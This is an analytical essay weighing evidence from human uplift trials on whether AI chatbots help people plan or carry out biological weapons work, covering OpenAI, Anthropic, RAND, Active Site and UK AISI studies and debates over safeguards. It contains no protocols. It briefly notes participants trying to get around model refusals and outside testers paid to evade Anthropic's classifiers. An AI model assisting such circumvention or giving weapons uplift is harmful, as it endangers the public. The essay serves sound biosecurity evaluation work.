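Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher on accuracy and 0.41 higher on completeness than students without it. GPT-4 didn't make either group faster, and OpenAI saw no trend in how inventive the answers were or how difficult participants found the tasks.

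OpenAI tested these differences with a Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives when researchers run many tests. If 50 comparisons contain only noise, two or three should still come out significant at the 5 percent level, so the correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, a difference needed a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant, and none of the differences met that threshold.

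That is a very demanding standard with 25 people in each group. By a standard calculation, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5 percent level would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). With the threshold at 0.001, the gain would have to be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledges that its trial could detect only very large effects. It adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, with no correction.

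OpenAI called the gain mild because it was less than one point out of ten, and inconclusive because it missed the corrected threshold. Neither judgment establishes how much harm a real gain of that size could do. Someone who thinks a few more capable experts could cause a catastrophe may worry about a small gain that is probably real, while someone who thinks laboratory work is the main obstacle may not worry even if the gain is certain.

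OpenAI agreed partly with each side. It thought GPT-4 might help experts get information about biological threats, and warned that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, while ordinary statistical tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms. But it also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, although bioterrorism remained rare. It inferred that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely than a lack of information to be holding attackers back, which is close to the practitioners' argument.

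Many readers took the result as reassurance. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called it "good news, sort of". *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the added risk as "negligible", which is too strong because the trial could have missed a substantial gain. Some people close to AI safety were reassured too. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, concluded that models didn't yet have a strong effect on people's ability to create bioweapons. Its author later added a note about an objection from Gary Marcus.

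### Whether Marcus's critique holds

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in February 2024 that the trial should leave people more worried than comforted. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it makes sense when researchers look for any pattern they can find, but that OpenAI had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He thought a simple test of that question would have given a significant result.

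He is largely right, and OpenAI's footnote supports him. The correction is also stricter than necessary here, because each person did all five tasks and the results were therefore related. But accuracy was only one of OpenAI's five measures, and three of the others showed no clear gain. Choosing accuracy after seeing the results would be a mild version of what the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus's proposed remedy, a larger trial of experts with a single test announced in advance, avoids this problem.

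His other statistical points are weaker. He wrote that OpenAI had not reported which test it used, but its appendix lists one-sided t-tests, with a second kind of test as a check. He also noted that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with AI than without it, and he compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison is fair only if the five results were independent, and they were not, because the same experts did every task. A few unusually good biologists who landed in the AI group by chance could have raised that group's scores on all five.

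Marcus highlighted one task on which 4 of the 25 experts with AI reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without, and described this as a fourfold increase in success. If AI made no difference and five experts were going to succeed anyway, at least four of them would end up in the AI group about 17 percent of the time. The result justifies a larger trial, as he said, but a difference of three people can't establish how big the effect is.

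His remaining arguments are true but don't depend on the data. He pointed out that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, that one successful malicious expert could be enough for a disaster, and that a study of GPT-4 can't show that GPT-5 is safe. These points would hold even if people with GPT-4 had scored the same as everyone else. They explain why he reads a small gain as a warning, but anyone who already shared his view of the stakes would have been worried before the trial.

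The trial is best read as moderate evidence that GPT-4 helped experts write more accurate answers. The evidence that it helped students is much weaker. Their gain was smaller, but the trial may have understated what GPT-4 could do for them because they spent time trying to get around the ordinary model's refusals.

### Anthropic's larger gains

In its trials, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others had the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards that would not refuse their requests. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans.

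People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, gave an uplift of 1.70 times. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave an uplift of 1.53 times when Deloitte applied its updated rubric. Every participant still made critical errors.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger and added safeguards as a precaution.

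The groups were too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.53 times from one of 2.8 times. Anthropic gives the internet group's score as 25 percent plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points describe how much individuals varied, the average is uncertain by about 4 points, and the uplift could be from 2.2 to 3.0 times with the Opus score held fixed. If they describe the uncertainty of the average, the range is from about 1.7 to more than 5 times.

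The upper threshold, an uplift of five times, had a different flaw in that no model could have reached it in this trial. The comparison group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a gain of 80 percentage points, was out of reach for the same reason. Opus 4 would have fallen short of five times however capable it was, so its distance from that threshold is weak grounds for reassurance.

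Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the results as an update to RAND's. It noted that Mouton and colleagues had themselves advised watching how the technology developed, and argued that models were now "showing clearer warning signs". This reading focuses on capability trends and treats an old null result as a starting point.

Better models probably explain part of the change, but the two studies also differ in other ways. RAND's teams had weeks and often met refusals, while Anthropic's participants had two days with a model that didn't refuse. The experts scored the plans on different scales. The comparison among Anthropic's own models is cleaner, and it showed greater uplift with the more capable model. Since then, scores may have risen more slowly than the models improved. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation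 for its 2026 model Mythos Preview, reports a virology planning trial with average scores of 27 percent without AI and up to 68 percent with it. Plans written with the new model still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also drew a warning from a pilot it ran in 2024, which showed no uplift from Claude. Eight people worked in a real laboratory, some of them with Claude, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The evidence is weak because, as the company acknowledges, the tasks were basic and eight people are very few. The result could reasonably unsettle someone who expected novices to fail and reassure someone who wanted to know whether Claude adds danger.

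OpenAI's position also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 its executives expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk classification, and that it was especially concerned about help for people with little scientific training. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, students had gained less than experts. Few companies were publishing evidence that could test such a change directly. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic but none for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

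### A better plan is not a weapon

Practitioners have the same objection to all four studies, however large the gains. Planning is an early part of the work that takes relatively few resources, and nobody in these studies had to carry out a plan. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, argued that a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment would hinder AI-assisted biotechnology for most users. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that written tasks can't substitute for physical work.

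OpenAI's scoring shows how easily two senses of "tacit" can be confused. OpenAI designed its completeness score to measure whether people had included all the "tacit information" a task required. By that it meant details that someone can write down, so even a perfect score would leave out the unconscious skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses.

Peppin and colleagues expanded the objection into a review of the whole literature, including the MIT, RAND and OpenAI studies and an earlier Anthropic test of Claude 3. They found no good evidence that the chatbots of the time raised the risk of an attack above what the internet already allowed, and knew of no experiment that linked better access to information with success at any later step toward an attack. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps from idea to attack, and suggested focusing on AI models built for biology, although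 they judged that these also posed limited risk at the time.

Peppin and colleagues' summary is a little more reassuring than the studies. They write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. But in RAND's study, the teams with AI did slightly worse, and Peppin and colleagues list the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear.

The review came largely from AI researchers. Aidan Peppin worked at the research lab of the AI company Cohere, and his co-authors included computer scientists from Stanford and MIT. They complained that papers in the young field of AI safety rarely cited established work on biological risk, and vice versa. Their review made one of the most thorough cases for skepticism, while the first prominent warning came from a group led by a biologist.

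Both sides can also use the same fact. Peppin and colleagues show how high the barriers are by citing an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for such work. One of their sources for the estimate is Esvelt, who titled a 2022 paper *Delay, detect, defend: Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics*.

People on the warning side reply that the early studies could not show safety either. RAND compared four teams with eight, and OpenAI had 25 people in each group. Both studies used 2023 models, which refused some of the participants' requests. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that nobody had reported a real case of biological misuse involving AI, so researchers could test only parts of the threat. Peppin and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the harm as a future risk and call it irresponsible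 to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to it.

The reply is a strong answer to anyone who claims these studies proved chatbots harmless. It is a weaker argument that chatbots were dangerous, because a null result from a small study is not evidence of danger. It also does not answer the practitioners' objection. A study a hundred times the size of RAND's would have given a precise estimate of how much AI improves plans, but it would not have shown whether the people who wrote the plans could carry them out.

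### What the four studies support together

The studies are fairly strong evidence that, by 2025, a leading model without safeguards could help people write much better plans than they could with the internet alone. The evidence on 2023 models is mixed. Experts probably gained a little from GPT-4, but RAND's teams showed no gain from models that often refused requests or gave misleading answers.

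Averaging the results would not make sense, because the MIT exercise produced no number and the other three studies used different tasks, scales and kinds of participant. The studies are also less independent than they look. Peppin and colleagues list Gryphon Scientific as a partner in both the RAND and OpenAI studies. Deloitte bought the firm in April 2024 and then graded Anthropic's plans. Shared graders make it easier to apply similar standards, but anything one firm tends to miss when judging plans could affect most of the evidence.

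None of the studies can show how much a higher planning score changes the chance of a successful attack, so readers have to estimate this from their own beliefs about what holds attackers back. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to convert its scores into real-world risk, but acknowledges that it is unsure how measured uplift translates into that risk.

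## The 2025 laboratory trial and its two readings

Active Site's eight-week trial tested whether novices can carry out laboratory work, which the planning studies could not test. Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of the core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, as did five of the 76 with only the internet, which gives no sign that AI helped. But the trial also measured many other outcomes, and the argument over it is largely about how much weight those deserve.

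### How the trial worked

The trial accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half of the participants were studying biological subjects, about a third were in other sciences or engineering, and the rest were in the humanities or something else. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group. They then worked four hours a day, five days a week, for hourly pay and a bonus at the end.

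The tasks modeled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the steps unconnected, so that completing them would not produce anything dangerous. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find their own method and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

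People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work relied on older models. Nobody in either group could email, message or post on a forum, so they could not ask another person for help.

The scientists who judged the samples did not know which participants had AI. People from both communities were involved in the trial. Vogel, who has criticized American threat assessments for neglecting tacit knowledge, sat on the advisory board, and Götting of SecureBio sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis. After the work ended, the researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material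 to reach it. They did so before learning who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favored either group.

### What the novices achieved

The percentages below count everyone who started, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
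| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without it. That gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the gap was significant (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

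These results are suggestive, but the statistical tests were lenient. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI and so gives a p-value about half as large as a two-sided test would. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each measured a different skill. OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons in its 2024 trial, and by that standard none of the differences in cell culture would be statistically significant.

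The gap in virus production may partly result from the gap in cell culture. About 53 people with AI and 42 without it got far enough to attempt virus production, and roughly 26 percent and 21 percent of them succeeded, respectively, so the two groups were closer than the table suggests. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on any one of them.

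Success was also concentrated in a few people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people in the whole trial would have finished all three core tasks, but nine did. The average effect of AI is therefore weak evidence of its effect on unusually able novices, who may matter most for the risk.

### The pooled estimate

Nine finishers are too few for a precise comparison. On the core tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the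 odds.

The researchers had expected much higher completion rates, with 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group finishing. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. They had chosen a sample size suited to much easier tasks than the ones they set.

After the main results proved inconclusive, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all.

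That probability depends on the model's starting assumptions. Its prior spread belief smoothly over many possible effects and gave no special weight to AI having no effect. Someone who began with a strong belief in no effect would end with a lower probability. The estimate also averages in easier work such as the warm-up, and it applies to a single task, not the whole sequence.

The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This result is less conclusive than it looks because each step depends on the ones before it, so a group that starts better will tend to lead throughout. It is good evidence that AI helped people get started, which is itself a modest benefit, but weaker evidence that AI would have helped more of them finish given more time.

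### The reassuring reading

Torres, the more reassured of the trial's two senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's records support this. In the cloning task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more heavily did not clearly do better at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

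These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point, which she also made to Hindustan Times, that untrained users can't tell good advice from bad. In the same article, Imperiale said that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

This reading is the most persuasive against the view that chatbots had already made novices dangerous. If AI had raised the success rate to anything like the 40 percent the researchers planned for, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. Righetti, who usually warns about the risk, accepts this. Writing for METR, he says the trial suggests that the risk from current models is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

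### Novices who learned cell culture without AI

The cell culture result is harder to reconcile with the practitioners' view of tacit knowledge. Biologists normally learn cell culture beside someone more experienced, because they must keep the cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Yet 42 of the 76 people who had the internet but no teacher or chatbot succeeded.

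Hong and colleagues say this success rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that people need direct mentorship to learn the skill. However, they had assumed a rate of 53 percent for this task when calculating how large the trial should be, so the result should surprise people who hold the mentorship view more than it surprised the trial's planners.

The planners' main errors were on the other two core tasks, cloning and virus production. They had assumed that people with only the internet would succeed 58.5 percent of the time at cloning and 42 percent of the time at virus production, but the actual rates were 18 and 12 percent. Unaided novices therefore did about as well as planned on the task that specialists most associate with hands-on judgment, and far worse than planned on the other two. Much of the difficulty with cloning came before the lab work, when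 participants had to work out on a computer which materials to use.

The popularity of YouTube suggests one explanation. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them, so it can convey some knowledge that written instructions leave out. If so, part of what practitioners call tacit knowledge has been available online for years. Jia and colleagues argue that beginners learn basic skills quickly because training material is easy to find and many procedures tolerate mistakes. Their examples include the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, though those students usually have instructors.

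This result weakens the general claim that an untrained person cannot learn delicate biological work alone. It does not refute the history of the weapons programs, because the trial gave people a fully equipped laboratory and a routine kind of cell. This result and the uplift result move estimates of risk in different directions. The more novices can do without AI, the higher the starting level of danger and the less AI can add to it.

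### The warning reading

Righetti bases the warning on the nine people with almost no laboratory experience who completed the core tasks within 156 hours. Five of them had no AI, so people who expect uplift to grow rely more on an explanation of why AI failed to help in 2025.

The best evidence for that explanation comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who studied the notebooks and chat transcripts of people with AI who attempted the cloning task. They found that many had asked for several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so it looked as though most had failed for lack of manual skill. By the new count, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. The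 12 successes are 41 percent of those.

Most of the people who failed at cloning had gone wrong in planning, where a better chatbot could have corrected them. But 17 of the 29 who got the plan right still failed, so the manual work was an obstacle too. The 41 percent success rate among those 29 probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice were likely more capable.

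By a rough calculation, perfect advice might have given a risk ratio of up to about 1.75 on cloning. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the task, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. That would be a meaningful gain, but the task would still be far from easy.

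Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, which agrees with what Rodriguez and colleagues found for 2026 models. A harder test suggests that the problem remains. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 27 percent of tasks that required it to develop a complete protocol. Most of its failures were errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch but a novice could not, and few came from missing knowledge. The cloning task in Active Site's trial was simplified, so a model could plausibly give good advice there and still fail most of the benchmark.

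GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the benchmark's 50 protocol tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. A trained biologist who could recognize the one good answer among several could therefore get much more from the model than its 27 percent pass rate suggests. This supports the warning about people with some training more than the warning about novices.

Other work suggests ways around the manual obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model wrote the scripts for a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled the intended DNA in all three runs. The model made programming errors at first but fixed them after seeing the error messages. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, compares Active Site's trial with the computer-based study of novices and argues that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster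 than the physical ones. It calls for testing a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has a robotic laboratory or trained staff carry it out. That arrangement would avoid most of the bench failures in Active Site's trial, but the novice would still need a working plan and a laboratory willing to run it.

### What the researchers conclude

Hong and colleagues take a position between the two readings. They think AI gave novices a modest benefit in mid-2025, and that an average gain of more than about 2.6 times on a single task is unlikely. They also say the trial may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users will all improve. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the results don't show that anyone could complete such a project alone.

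According to Active Site's plain-language account, the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI did not have a large effect. This careful wording is consistent with both senior authors' views. Righetti says the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He and Torres disagree more about how much the trial's results matter now than about what happened in 2025.

### Two readers of one result

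A simple calculation shows how two reasonable people can learn from the trial and still disagree. It uses only the number of people who finished the core tasks, and takes the true success rate with the internet alone to be exactly 6.6 percent. It gives the probability that exactly 4 of 77 people with AI would finish if AI multiplied that rate by 1, 1.4, 2 or about 4. The last would raise the rate to 27 percent, the typical forecast for the AI group.

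The chance of exactly four successes is C(77, 4) × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³, where p is the success rate with AI and C(77, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 people out of 77. Bayes' rule multiplies each reader's prior for each possibility by the chance of four successes under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The priors here are invented. The first reader starts out thinking AI probably does nothing for novices, and the second is nearly sure it does something.

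| Effect of AI on success | Chance of exactly 4 in 77 | First reader, before and after | Second reader, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 60% → 80% | 10% → 38% |
| 1.4 times | 0.083 | 30% → 19% | 30% → 54% |
| 2 times | 0.013 | 9% → 1% | 30% → 9% |
| About 4 times | Under 0.000001 | 1% → 0% | 30% → 0% |

For the first reader, 0.60 × 0.176 is 0.106, and the four products add up to 0.132, so the probability of no effect is 0.106 divided by 0.132, or 80 percent. For the second reader, the same steps give a 38 percent probability of no effect and a 62 percent probability of some effect.

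One reader thinks there is probably no uplift and the other thinks there probably is, so each can still say that the evidence favors their side. But their estimates of the size of the uplift have moved much closer together. The first reader's average estimate of the multiplier falls from 1.24 to 1.09, and the second's from 2.35 to 1.30. Both have practically ruled out the large effect. The trial was most informative about this possibility, which had worried people who extrapolated from benchmarks, and least informative about whether AI gives a small benefit or none.

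The calculation is less precise than it looks, mainly because the internet-only rate of 6.6 percent is itself an estimate. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent. If the true rate was 3 percent, then 5.2 percent with AI would be a sign of uplift. If it was 12 percent, AI may have hindered participants.

One way to allow for this is to treat every possible internet-only rate as equally likely beforehand and to use the results from both groups. This weakens the evidence against a doubling, because the result is now only about four times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles success, compared with about 13 times when the rate is held fixed. The first reader ends up about 75 percent confident that AI has no effect, and the second about 72 percent confident that it has some effect, so the gap between them is wider than before.

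The trial still practically rules out a 27 percent success rate among novices with AI, but it doesn't rule out a fourfold increase from a much lower starting point, such as from 2 percent to 8 percent. The second reader, who had put the probability of a fourfold effect at 30 percent, should still put it at about 2 percent. The difference between the multiplier and the success rate matters because people who worry about rare, capable attackers may care more about the multiplier, while those who worry about large numbers of amateurs may care more about the success rate.

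The four possibilities also leave out the chance that AI lowers the success rate, although bad advice could plausibly slow people down. A rate one-fifth lower with AI fits the four successes slightly better than no effect does. The calculation also ignores cell culture and all the intermediate steps, and including them would move both readers toward a small benefit. How far they should move depends on whether they trust evidence that the researchers did not choose in advance as their main measure.

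### The UK institute's findings

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a more worrying result about novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using AI as for people with only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

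Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely" and said the institute had tested the ability in a real laboratory. Both statements overstate the result. The institute's figure compares odds, so if 20 percent of the internet group had written feasible protocols, for example, 54 percent of the AI group would have done so, or 2.7 times the internet group's share. In the laboratory work, the institute tested selected AI-written protocols to confirm that a high score meant a workable protocol. It did not have novices carry out their own.

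The finding is therefore much like those of the planning studies, but with a larger measured gain. It also fits Active Site's result better than it first appears to, because Active Site's AI group made its clearest progress in the early steps, where knowing what to do matters most.

Transformer also quotes the institute as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This is closer to Active Site's question, but it does not necessarily contradict Active Site's result, because novices in that trial also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and about as many succeeded without it. The institute said it aimed to publish more of its research on how people's use of models affects their laboratory work. Until it does, this claim should carry less weight than a trial whose numbers anyone can check.

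The institute's technical tests also give some support to Rodriguez and colleagues. The institute found that models in 2025 could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a piece of DNA but struggled to complete the design, sometimes putting the parts in the wrong order. Novices in Active Site's trial got bad advice on a similar problem. So the institute's evidence is consistent with the view that chatbots in 2025 were already excellent at explaining procedures but unreliable at the computer work that comes before them.

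### The case for testing trained biologists

The most important gap in the laboratory evidence concerns people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Several findings are consistent with this, including the larger gains of experts in OpenAI's 2024 trial. Torres, who is more cautious, told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people skilled at using AI.

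Active Site's trial can't show whether AI helps experienced biologists more or less than beginners. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI on cell culture. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so they were comparing people with almost no experience to people with slightly more.

Active Site wants to extend its method to other groups, such as PhD students, and to other skills and tools. Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting trials of experts now because the designs will take time to get right. Experts differ from one another far more than novices do, so two randomly chosen groups could easily be unequal in skill. One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare the two results. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and what experts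 learn on the first could affect how they do on the second.

Righetti, who helped run the trial, also thinks money is less of an obstacle than it seems. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and a benchmark loses much of its value once models have beaten it. He says his proposal for trials twice a year works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem, which it can't do once it has released the model for anyone to download.

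Righetti also warns against treating a trial as conclusive, because it will have understated the risk if others later build tools that make the model easier to use. Active Site's design could also have overstated some kinds of uplift, because participants had models without the safety filters that ordinary users face. Righetti recommends recording predictions before each trial, so that readers can see afterward what the result should change. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

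Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in the year. By early November, no results from it were public, and no one had published a laboratory trial of AI with trained biologists.

Even a much larger program of trials would have to use harmless substitutes. According to Hindustan Times, making components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the treaty that bans such weapons. No public experiment has shown whether AI helps anyone make a virus that causes disease, or keep a biological agent usable long enough to produce it in quantity.

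## Who must prove what before safeguards are required

Two people can agree on every number in an uplift study and still disagree about what an AI company should do next. Active Site's trial, for example, did not show that AI helps novices, but it did not rule out that AI doubles their success rate. Someone who wants proof of harm before a company restricts its model will see no case for safeguards in this result, while someone who wants proof of safety before a company leaves its model unrestricted will think safeguards are still needed.

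### One estimate, two decisions

Suppose two readers both think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The first wants safeguards only once someone has shown with 95 percent confidence that the danger is real. The second wants safeguards until someone has shown that the chance is below 5 percent. So she would leave the model unrestricted, and he would restrict it. More discussion of the evidence won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the probability.

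The burden of proof also determines who bears the consequences when evidence is lacking. If safeguards are required only after harm is demonstrated, a company that runs a tiny trial, or none, can release its model without them. If the company must first rule out harm, it has to restrict the model or pay for a better trial.

No study can rule out a risk completely. Even if none of the 77 people with AI had finished Active Site's core tasks, the result would still have been compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.8 percent. Anyone who wants harm ruled out therefore has to say how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise no model could pass.

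### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has said it will add protection to a model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger protections apply to models that reach a threshold, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". This is a version of the second reader's rule, without a number for "sufficiently far".

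When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After the planning trials in which Opus 4 came close to the company's limit, Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would provide such help.

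The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related help. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and uses more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

The rule still allowed Anthropic to release Claude Sonnet 4, which had given less uplift in the same trials, under the lower ASL-2 standard. Protecting Opus 4 also took less extra effort than it might have, because the company had started preparing the protections before it had a model that might need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

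Anthropic's staff could agree on this step without agreeing about the danger. The company describes biological misuse of AI as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and says the size of the risk is "a source of healthy debate" internally. Under the second reader's rule, a colleague who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent would both turn on the safeguards.

### Weak evidence and a justified step

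A few weeks later, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examined the decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing and concluded that the tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons" (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots). They also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

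These conclusions are consistent because Ho and Berg thought the tests gave little evidence either way. Once models had outscored the experts on benchmarks, the scores could no longer rule out danger, but they didn't demonstrate it either. Yet benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

Companies had published too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge those tests. Ho and Berg accepted that some details could help attackers, but doubted that this explained all the secrecy. They pointed out that companies have a reason to test too little, because finding a danger creates extra work. As far as they knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. A rule that requires proof of harm would have put the least pressure on those four companies.

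Ho and Berg also considered skeptics' objections that the tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. They agreed that the tests mostly miss both, but thought skeptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. They also noted that worried readers could reply that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

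Active Site published its trial eight months later, and the results weakened the evidence that mid-2025 models could make amateurs dangerous. People who want harm demonstrated before safeguards are required can fairly call ASL-3 a false alarm, at least for novices. Those who want harm ruled out before safeguards are waived can reply that the trial did not rule it out, and that Anthropic had to decide without the results.

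### OpenAI's "High" designation

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as "High" in biology and chemistry under the company's Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy. A High model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but was taking "a precautionary approach".

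The company's test results were mixed. The model scored in the top fifth of PhD experts on questions about practical know-how, but it did worse than the typical PhD scientist at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They found it substantially helpful for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience, but thought its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. These results are better evidence of uplift for people with training than for the novices in OpenAI's definition.

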